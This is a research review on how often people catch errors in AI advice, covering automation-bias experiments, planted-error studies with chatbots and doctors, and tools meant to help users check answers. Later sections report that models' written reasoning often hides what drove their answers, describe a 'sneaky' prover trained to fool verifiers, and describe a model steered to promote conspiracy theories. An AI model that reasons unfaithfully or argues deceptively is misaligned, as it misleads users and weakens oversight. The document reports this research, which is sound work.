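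Linda Skitka and colleagues reported stronger evidence for this second explanation in 1999. They gave students a simulated flying task in which everyone had the same gauges, which were always correct and took no special skill to read. Half the students also had an aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid missed an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% among students who had only the gauges.

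In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues recorded what information 24 people looked at while running a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could verify each diagnosis by calling up data about the plant, but they generally called up too little. Those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

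Both explanations are therefore partly right, and how much each explains varies with the task. Weak numeracy made students less likely to question a calculator, which suggests inability. The stronger writers who missed errors with the checker on, and the students who neglected their gauges, had the necessary skill. The evidence leans towards neglected data as the cause of the extra harm from wrong advice, but the direct comparisons are small. Sarter and Schroeder had nine pilots in each group, and Rovira and colleagues had 18 people in all. The similar results across several different tasks are more persuasive than any single result.

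These experiments also made people decide quickly. An approach to a runway leaves little time to weigh a diagnosis, and the military tasks were urgent too. People under such pressure may skip a check they would make with an hour to spare, so the results probably exaggerate how often people neglect the evidence when they aren't rushed. The tenant can spend a week on the assistant's recommendation to leave, but the extra time is of limited use because much of that advice can't be checked against anything like a cockpit gauge.

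Pilots also get a second chance to notice a mistake. In McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), 30 flying instructors each made 28 simulated approaches with a decision aid for icing. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and half saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working. They could correct themselves because an aircraft reacts to the controls almost immediately, whereas the tenant may need months to find out whether leaving was a mistake.

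## How often do users of generative AI catch wrong reasoning?

Unlike pilots, people who consult a chatbot are rarely under time pressure. They can reread the question, go through the answer line by line and work out a sum on paper. Researchers have begun to test how often users notice wrong reasoning, usually by planting errors in a real language model's answers.

### Puzzles with planted errors

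Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven short reasoning puzzles each, for 9,593 trials in all. Most participants could consult the language model GPT-4o as much as they liked in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and a wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short, confident justification. Participants typed in their own final answers and were free to ignore the model.

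In the first of three experiments, the 121 people without an assistant got 46% of the puzzles right. The other 238 got 71% right when the assistant was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include the puzzles, nearly half, for which they never opened the chat. Across all three experiments, people who opened the chat and received a wrong answer accepted it 73% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 20%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7%.

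Shaw and Nave call accepting an assistant's wrong answer "cognitive surrender", and reserve "cognitive offloading" for people who rejected it and solved the puzzle. In the wider sense of offloading, both groups offloaded some of the work but endorsed different answers. "Surrender" also describes a state of mind that the experiment could not observe. Someone who typed the assistant's wrong answer may have accepted it without thinking, or thought about the puzzle and made the same mistake.

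The assistant also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people who had it rated their confidence in their answers at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who got more wrong answers from the assistant weren't significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persists even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

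### A few seconds' arithmetic

The puzzles are of the type used in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Many people answer 10 cents. To test this, they only have to put the number back into the question. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10, and the two together cost $1.20, which is too much. The right answer comes from letting $b$ be the price of the ball:

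$$b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, \quad\text{so}\quad b = 0.05.$$

In another puzzle of this type, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. When did it cover half the lake? The correct answer is day 47. The tempting answer, day 24, is wrong because the patch would then cover the whole lake on day 25.

These answers are inferences, since no record states the price of the ball, but checking one takes only a few seconds and primary-school arithmetic. Even people who can't solve the puzzle can check an answer to it. The high acceptance rate therefore mainly shows that people didn't check.

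It doesn't show that the assistant caused all the errors, because the planted answer was the one that people tend to reach by themselves. A rough estimate can separate the two. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat for 52.8% of the puzzles on which the assistant was set to be wrong. If they did as well on the other puzzles as the group with no assistant, their success rate after opening the chat must have been about

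$$\frac{31.5\% - 0.472 \times 45.8\%}{0.528} \approx 19\%.$$

Out of every 100 people who consulted the faulty assistant, about 54 got the puzzle wrong but would have done so anyway, 27 got it wrong but would have solved it alone, and 19 got it right. The split is approximate because the people who opened the chat trusted AI more than the others and may also have differed in ability. Still, it suggests that the assistant often confirmed a mistake the participant was already likely to make. Such mistakes are hard to catch because people have no reason to recheck an answer that matches their first guess.

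Participants also had little reason to expect errors. Without the hidden instructions, current models rarely get such well-known puzzles wrong, so a person who solves fewer than half of them alone would normally get more right by accepting the model's answers.

### Pay, feedback and time

In the third experiment, with 450 people online, Shaw and Nave offered about half of the participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback.

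Participants who received pay and feedback also accepted more of the assistant's right answers (92%, compared with 88%), so they were not simply distrusting everything. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which measures how well people told them apart, was about 8 percentage points without pay and feedback and about 35 with them. Many participants must therefore have been able to catch the errors all along.

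The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Pay alone reduced overreliance in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but small prizes did little to help the students with the rigged calculator. Feedback may have mattered more in this experiment because it also showed people that the assistant was often wrong. Few users get that kind of feedback outside a laboratory.

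The second experiment, with 485 people, tested the opposite condition by giving about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. The table combines the experiments and includes only cases where someone consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer.

| Condition | Accepted the wrong answer | Rejected it and solved the puzzle | Rejected it but was still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 73% | 20% | 7% |
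| Pay and feedback | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 30-second limit | 80% | 6% | 14% |

Even with pay and feedback, most people who received a wrong answer accepted it, and lack of skill explains only part of this. Each participant also did one puzzle without the assistant. Those with pay and feedback solved 64% of these puzzles, but only 46% of the puzzles on which the assistant was set to be wrong.

Participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had more than four times the usual odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. However, they rated their trust after finishing the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the assistant. Participants who were one standard deviation above average in "need for cognition", which is how much people enjoy thinking hard, had less than half the usual odds of accepting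 a wrong answer. The odds were almost two thirds lower for those with a higher score on a two-minute test of reasoning.

### When the answer is harder to test

Most work people delegate takes longer to check than adding up the price of a bat and a ball. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* that for complex problems the difficulty has moved from producing solutions to verifying them. They surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. Each survey included the same four problems, ranging from "What is 20% of 150?" to a linear programming problem, which asks for the most profitable plan within certain limits.

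Respondents in the last survey could use ChatGPT, and 95%, 81%, 67% and 48% of their answers to the four problems were correct, from the easiest problem to the hardest. On the hardest, 94% of the ChatGPT users who rated their solution thought it was correct, and 80% thought they could prove it. A user can easily check that a proposed plan stays within the limits, but it is harder to show that no other plan earns more.

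The size of this overconfidence is uncertain. The gap between belief and performance is 34.6 percentage points in the paper's abstract, which uses the second survey. For the third survey, the gap is 46.0 points in the text but 80.8 in a summary table, because the table lists 13.0% of the answers as correct instead of 47.8%. The 46.0 figure also compares different groups, since only ChatGPT users rated their solutions but the accuracy rate covers everyone.

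We can still estimate the smallest and largest possible gap. The 94% appears to be 15 people out of 16, and 11 of the 23 submitted answers were right. If all 11 right answers came from those 16 people, 69% of them were right and the gap was 25 points. If the other seven people were all right, only four of the 16 were, and the gap was 69 points. The ChatGPT users were therefore too confident as a group, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

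The study also does not show how often people catch an AI's errors. Hümmer and colleagues did not plant any errors, and a wrong answer may have been the respondent's own. Respondents also rated their own ability to verify answers, and the share who felt able to check difficult problems rose from 86% to 91% and then fell to 68%. The share who used AI for such problems rose from 52% to 74%. This fits a verification bottleneck, but the three surveys had partly different respondents and no comparison group, so a change in who answered could have produced the same pattern.

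### Doctors who received wrong advice

Stronger evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have given professionals wrong advice about cases with known diagnoses. Doctors usually have no bounded check for a diagnosis when they make it. To judge a chatbot's diagnosis, they have to weigh the symptoms, test results and alternatives, which is most of the work of diagnosing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors had the original recommendations, and the other half had a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

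Doctors given the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was also correct more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%. The training did not fully protect the doctors from errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the whole difference in first-choice diagnoses came from the three flawed cases and was about 29 percentage points there. The doctors with flawed advice would then still have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases, a much better result than participants achieved on the puzzles. But according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and the rest could not have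 been misled by its advice. The comparison group had correct advice, so the 29 points include the loss of useful help as well as any harm from the errors.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used a model's own mistakes instead of planted ones in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group saw GPT-4's single best guess with little or no explanation. The guess was wrong in five cases, and in those cases the radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis only about 25% to 31% of the time. Another group saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses and followed a wrong first choice much more often.

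Radiologists who saw a single guess from GPT-4 rejected most wrong diagnoses, although these were hard to check, while ordinary participants accepted most wrong answers that were easy to check. Skill and motivation probably explain part of the difference, since the radiologists had an average of almost 14 years' medical experience and were doing their own kind of work. The kind of error also matters, because a radiologist working alone is unlikely to write down exactly the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4, whereas people often reach the planted puzzle answer unaided. Radiologists who rejected GPT-4's diagnosis may still have replaced it with another wrong one.

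Doctors can also miss an error that they could find by counting outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute had 105 doctors treat 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. A supposed AI system, which was not a language model, had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels meant nothing, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately.

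The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale where the right answer for both groups was 50, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. Their own choices had made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, the expected share of recoveries is

$$0.893 \times 70\% + 0.107 \times 20\% \approx 65\%$$

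among patients labelled highly sensitive, and about 48% among the rest. To see through this, a doctor had to compare only the patients who had received the drug. Medical training offered little protection, presumably because the disease was invented and the doctors had no relevant knowledge to set against the label.

Users who reject all of a model's advice avoid its errors but also lose the benefit of its correct answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain, yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with the model had evidently missed or rejected much of what it got right.

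### What users say about checking

Surveys cover a wider range of work than these experiments, but they provide less certain evidence of what people do. Lee and colleagues collected 936 real examples of generative AI use at work from the 319 knowledge workers they surveyed. The respondents said they spent less effort gathering information and more verifying it. They also described adapting the AI's responses to their needs instead of solving problems themselves, and supervising tasks instead of carrying them out.

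Respondents who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. This agrees with the finding that people who trusted AI were more likely to accept wrong puzzle answers. The correlation doesn't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People may trust the AI most with easy tasks that need little thought, or may come to trust it because they never look for its mistakes.

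Self-reports are limited evidence of how often users catch errors, because users can't report the errors they missed. Someone who checks carefully and finds nothing could give the same account as someone who checks carelessly and overlooks three errors.

People also seem to be poor judges of whether an AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Rankings improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot's influence higher than did students whose accuracy had not changed, so they could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not reliably whether the change was for the better. The survey by Lee and colleagues is therefore good evidence that users see checking as a growing part of their work, but it can't measure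 how well they check.

### What expertise changes

The clearest comparison of more and less experienced people used a simulated aid, not a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious an image is. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

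| Experience of the radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the aid's suggestion was correct, but by almost 26 points when it was wrong. A hospital that looked only at overall results while the aid worked well could wrongly conclude that experience no longer mattered. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. They had the images that would have exposed the error and the training to read them, so lack of skill can't explain all of these failures.

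*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Expertise makes answers easier to check, so the two findings may have the same cause. Experts are also more likely to have their own answer before they see the AI's, and a disagreement gives them a reason to check.

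Novices don't always defer, however. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students gave unusually little weight to advice they believed came from ChatGPT. Warning them that it could be wrong made no meaningful difference. Distrust may protect such students from bad advice, but if they don't know enough to judge the advice, they will also reject some that is good.

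Which errors experts catch also depends on what they look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists judged a model's answers to questions about research in their fields. One saw that an answer treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible, an error that only someone who knew the subject was likely to notice. But the specialists overlooked invented citations, which anyone could have caught with a search. The paper suggests that they didn't know models often invent citations and had too little time to look them up.

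Dratsch's comparison doesn't measure how well experts and novices catch errors in a language model's reasoning, because it involved a category on a scale rather than an argument. An argument may persuade novices, but it also gives experts more places to find a mistake. To separate skill from effort, researchers could show both groups the same faulty arguments, only some of which can be checked with a limited amount of work, and vary what each person earns for a correct verdict. If higher pay helped novices only with the easily checked arguments, their remaining errors would mostly reflect a lack of skill. Participants should also have to say whether they see an error and where, because a wrong final answer doesn't show whether someone noticed a problem but failed to solve it.

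Another gap in the evidence is how often users catch errors at realistic error rates. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time, and so was the advice in Pakistan. In a trial in working primary care clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 of a model's outputs and judged only 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, but these totals don't show what they did with the 42 bad outputs. People may check less when one answer in 24 is wrong than when one in two is.

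All of the experiments also depended on an answer key, since the researchers had to know the right price or diagnosis to count the mistakes. No one has a key for the tenant's question about whether to leave the flat. Researchers could plant a false premise in the assistant's advice and count how many tenants notice it. But to measure how often tenants catch a poor judgement that rests on true premises, they would first have to agree on what a good judgement would have been.

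## Do sources and explanations help users find errors?

The assistant in Shaw and Nave's experiment justified every answer, and people still accepted most of the wrong ones. Other assistants quote a passage, link to a source or explain their reasoning step by step. Designers hope that a wrong answer will come with a bad reason or a source that contradicts it, and that the user will notice.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

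Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves the joint decisions of a person and an AI only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. By improvement they mean that the two together do better than either would alone. In one of their examples, a person sorts images correctly 80% of the time and an AI only 10% of the time, but its explanations let the person recognise every correct answer. The person accepts those answers and sorts the other images unaided. If $a$ is the AI's accuracy and $h$ the person's, together they get

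$$a + (1-a)\,h = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$$

of the images right. This is higher than both $a$ and $h$ unless one of them is 0 or 100%, so even a very poor AI can help someone who can check its answers. Without the check, the person would do better to ignore it.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, often because it only showed which features had influenced a prediction, such as a prediction that a defendant would reoffend. In 21 of these 24, the person and the AI together did not beat the better of the two alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so without the explanation. In the remaining five results, the explanation allowed verification, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The split is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed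 verification, with the published results available to them.

Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can help readers check some answers but not others. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted biography, the reader can confirm the answer immediately. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. A reader who checks only the highlighted text would find the praise but miss the end of the review, which calls the film terrible.

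Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on how hard the task is without help. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Seeing the path did not clearly reduce overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but it did in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, presumably because following a line there was much easier than searching for the way out.

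Another group received the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which was harder to follow, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue wherever it continued beyond a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

These mazes were an unusually favourable test of explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible fault, such as a line through a wall, that anyone who knows what a maze is could recognise. When a language model explains a wrong answer in fluent prose, there may be no fault that is so easy to see.

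### The article, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the kinds of support that current assistants offer. They had a language model extract five answers from each of three news articles about endangered animals. The answers covered a study's location, the digital technology it used, the threat to the animal, the findings and the recommendations. On average, 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong. The same model had written these wrong answers when instructed to make them plausible but incorrect. For example, an answer about the capercaillie, a large grouse, might give "Alberta, Canada" as the location of a study in Scotland.

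The 162 participants, all members of the public, judged whether each answer was correct. A third had the whole article, a third had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the rest had a language model's explanation without the article.

| | Whole article | Retrieved passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
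| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The explanations saved the most time, and chance could explain the differences in overall accuracy. But people with explanations were significantly worse at spotting the wrong answers. The totals show roughly how much worse. Let $A$ be the share of all answers that a group accepted, $C$ the share of its judgements that were right, and $w$ the share of wrong answers it accepted. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, then

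$$w = \frac{A - C + 0.3}{0.6}.$$

By this calculation, the groups accepted about 26% of the wrong answers when shown the whole article, 19% when shown passages and 60% when shown explanations. They accepted about 91%, 84% and 98% of the right answers, respectively. The explanation group therefore made up for most of its missed errors by rarely rejecting correct answers.

A company that measured only how often users judged answers correctly could easily miss this problem, especially if errors were rare. Suppose 5% of the answers were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The explanation group would judge about 95% of answers correctly, compared with 90% for people with the whole article, but would still accept 60% of the wrong answers.

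Irons and colleagues also looked separately at simple answers (the location and the technology) and synthesised answers, which drew together several parts of the article (the threats, the main finding and the recommendations). For simple answers, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. For synthesised answers, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the whole article. People with passages fell in between, but did not differ significantly from those with the whole article. This analysis was exploratory, so an experiment designed to test the result needs to confirm it.

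Even the synthesised answers could be checked against a text. A reader of the capercaillie article could find out whether feeding predators had reduced the share of nests raided from 53% to 22%. In this respect the answers were more like the tenant's notice period than the advice to leave. The experiment doesn't show how explanations affect people's judgement of advice that no document contains, which they couldn't check by reading a whole article instead.

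The design may also have made explanations look less helpful than they can be. Irons and colleagues instructed the explaining model to justify the answer, although it sometimes flagged a wrong one instead. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Participants who believed this had reason to treat a justification as a second opinion. They also had no text to compare it with.

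### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An earlier experiment avoided both problems. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether claims were true, without telling it which side to take. The claims came from a game in which players wrote statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. Each of 80 participants judged 20 claims, with one of five kinds of support. The table's columns separate claims the model judged correctly from those it got wrong.

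| What participants saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the model was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. Accuracy was 35% with the explanation alone and 43% with both the explanation and the passages, but with only 16 people in each group, chance could explain the difference. People given both took about as long as those given only the passages, so the explanation did not save time.

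These results complicate Fok and Weld's thesis because they show that a chance to verify isn't enough for better joint decisions, though it may be necessary. The model was right about 78% of the time. At the rates in the table, people who had both its explanation and the passages would be right about 77% of the time, even though this material often allowed verification. The passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, and some people misread the evidence they had.

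When participants who had only the explanation correctly rejected it, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 said it was false that a judge had died in Massachusetts and been taken to New York for burial, then gave details showing that it was true. Participants who also had the passages relied mainly on them. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and if newer models contradict themselves less often, users will have fewer such clues.

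In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the value of such clues with answers from newer systems. They gave 308 people yes-or-no questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. One wrong response stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contained such an inconsistency, and with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent.

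Kim and colleagues also varied whether a response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions on which the wrong answer seemed more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but people with links still agreed with right answers only about five percentage points more often than wrong ones.

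One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. People answered correctly 60% of the time when they opened a link, compared with 49% when they had links but didn't open any. Those who clicked may have been more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Irons and colleagues, by contrast, discarded responses from people who had not looked at the supporting material. Their results therefore show how well passages work when people read them, but many users of a real assistant won't read them.

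More recent work suggests that models can argue persuasively for false conclusions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. It substantially changed average belief in both directions, and true arguments had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the model as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy. However, debunking produced more of the large changes in belief. Later corrections also reversed the effect of the false arguments, but they came from researchers who knew that the model had misled people.

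A clearer layout may not help much either. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided a model's solutions to school mathematics problems into steps, each containing everything needed to check it. The 80 participants each judged two right and two wrong solutions. Those with the new layout found it more useful and easier to use, but they classified 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for those with ordinary step-by-step solutions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new layout recognised any mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 others. Schröppel suggests that the new solutions' length, about three times that of the ordinary ones, may have cancelled out their benefits.

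Readers also judge an argument partly by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning about moral scenarios and found that users often overlooked flawed reasoning when they agreed with the conclusion. A tenant who already wants to leave is therefore more likely to miss errors in an assistant's argument for leaving, however clearly it is written.

### Is the stated reasoning the real reasoning?

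Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A user may assume these steps show how the model reached its answer. Researchers call the steps faithful if they do.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes this idea more exact by setting three conditions. The steps should determine the answer, they should include everything in the question that influenced it, and changing them should change the answer. The last condition rules out a model that gets its answer directly from the question and then writes steps to justify it. Those steps would fit the answer, but the model would have given the same answer with different steps.

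Researchers often test whether a model's written steps are faithful by putting a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the steps don't mention it, they omit something that affected the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when models trained to reason relied on such a hint, the rate at which they mentioned it was often below 20%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this result among extensive evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

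*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions, without planted hints. One sign was that a model answered yes to two contradictory questions and gave a different argument for each. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still sometimes unfaithful.

Another test removes a step from a model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 models. For most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the missing step was false or irrelevant, since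 the model may be able to work it out again.

The faithfulness of written reasoning seems to vary with the task as well as the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that this reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that models sometimes keep writing steps long after they have settled on an answer. If so, users should be most skeptical of the reasoning on easy questions, which a model can answer without writing out any steps.

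Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the user can check it. People, too, often reach a conclusion by intuition and work out the reasons later. If an argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, the conclusion is true, however the assistant arrived at it. For example, a user can check proposed factors of 8,633 by multiplying them. But a faithful explanation may be useless for checking. The thousands of numbers inside a large statistical model describe exactly how it makes a prediction, but nobody can judge the prediction by reading them.

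This defence works fully only for arguments that prove their conclusion, because a new fact can't overturn a valid proof with true premises. It can overturn advice that weighs reasons against each other. Suppose the tenant mentions being tired of the flat, and this remark leads the assistant to recommend moving. The assistant then lists falling rents, the short notice period and a good choice of flats nearby. The tenant could confirm all three points and still be misled, because the assistant left out the cost of moving and the risk of losing part of the deposit. The tenant might have looked for such gaps if the assistant had disclosed the remark's influence.

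Checking the stated reasons can also take expertise. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a fact-checker review a model's reasoning and have steps removed or corrected before the model continues. In one example, the model relied on an inauthentic source and treated a ban on assault weapons as a ban on all guns. Professional fact-checkers had avoided both mistakes. Evaluators preferred the system to an ordinary conversation with the model, but it helps experts better apply knowledge that a lay user may not have.

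### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can train a model to produce arguments that users can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. Legible reasoning doesn't have to be faithful, because a reader can check a solution without knowing how the model found it.

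The method trains two models in turn. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger one, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. It is rewarded most for a solution that convinces the verifier and is correct, in the helpful role, or wrong, in the sneaky role. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

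Ideally, training would achieve what Kirchner and colleagues call completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same type that is trying to deceive it. Neither property holds perfectly in practice, but the verifier became harder to fool as training went on.

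Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to judge the solutions under a time limit. As training progressed, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. So solutions that convince a small model also tend to convince people, whether or not they are correct. This is encouraging for a developer who releases only the helpful version, but the same procedure can also produce a model whose mistakes are harder for people to find.

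The model trained for checkability solved fewer problems than a model trained only to reach correct answers, whose solutions people found hard to evaluate. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the tax by using one model to find the solution and another to translate it into a form that is easy to check. The user then reads a text that is deliberately different from the reasoning that produced the answer, which is not a disadvantage as long as the text can be checked on its merits.

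Kirchner and colleagues relied on problems with known answers, because the training has to reward correct solutions and penalise wrong ones. Formal proofs can be checked without a known answer, but decisions like the tenant's have neither. If developers trained a model on people's opinions of its advice instead, they would risk rewarding arguments that merely sound good.

### A second model as critic

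A user who can't find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it when someone points it out. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) by having a language model criticise summaries. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them.

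In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested models that look for errors in computer code. These critic models found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. The reviewers could reject some of the critic's false reports because they could read code. Someone who can't program would have had to accept them without checking.

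Another approach is to have models debate each other. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models defend different answers to questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no debate to read. The debaters could support their case with quotations that the system had checked against the story. As Kirchner and colleagues point out, the debater's advantage in experiments like this is access to a text. The judges could understand the information they lacked, and a verified quotation can supply it. The result is therefore better evidence about claims that can be checked against a record than about reasoning too difficult for the judge to follow.

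Si and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which GPT-3.5 generated arguments for and against each claim. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims where the model's single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. People often chose the side that seemed more convincing, and an invented fact could make a false claim sound convincing. In one case, the model supported the false claim that a baseball manager ranked third in career wins, when he actually ranked fifth, by repeating the false ranking as if Wikipedia supported it.

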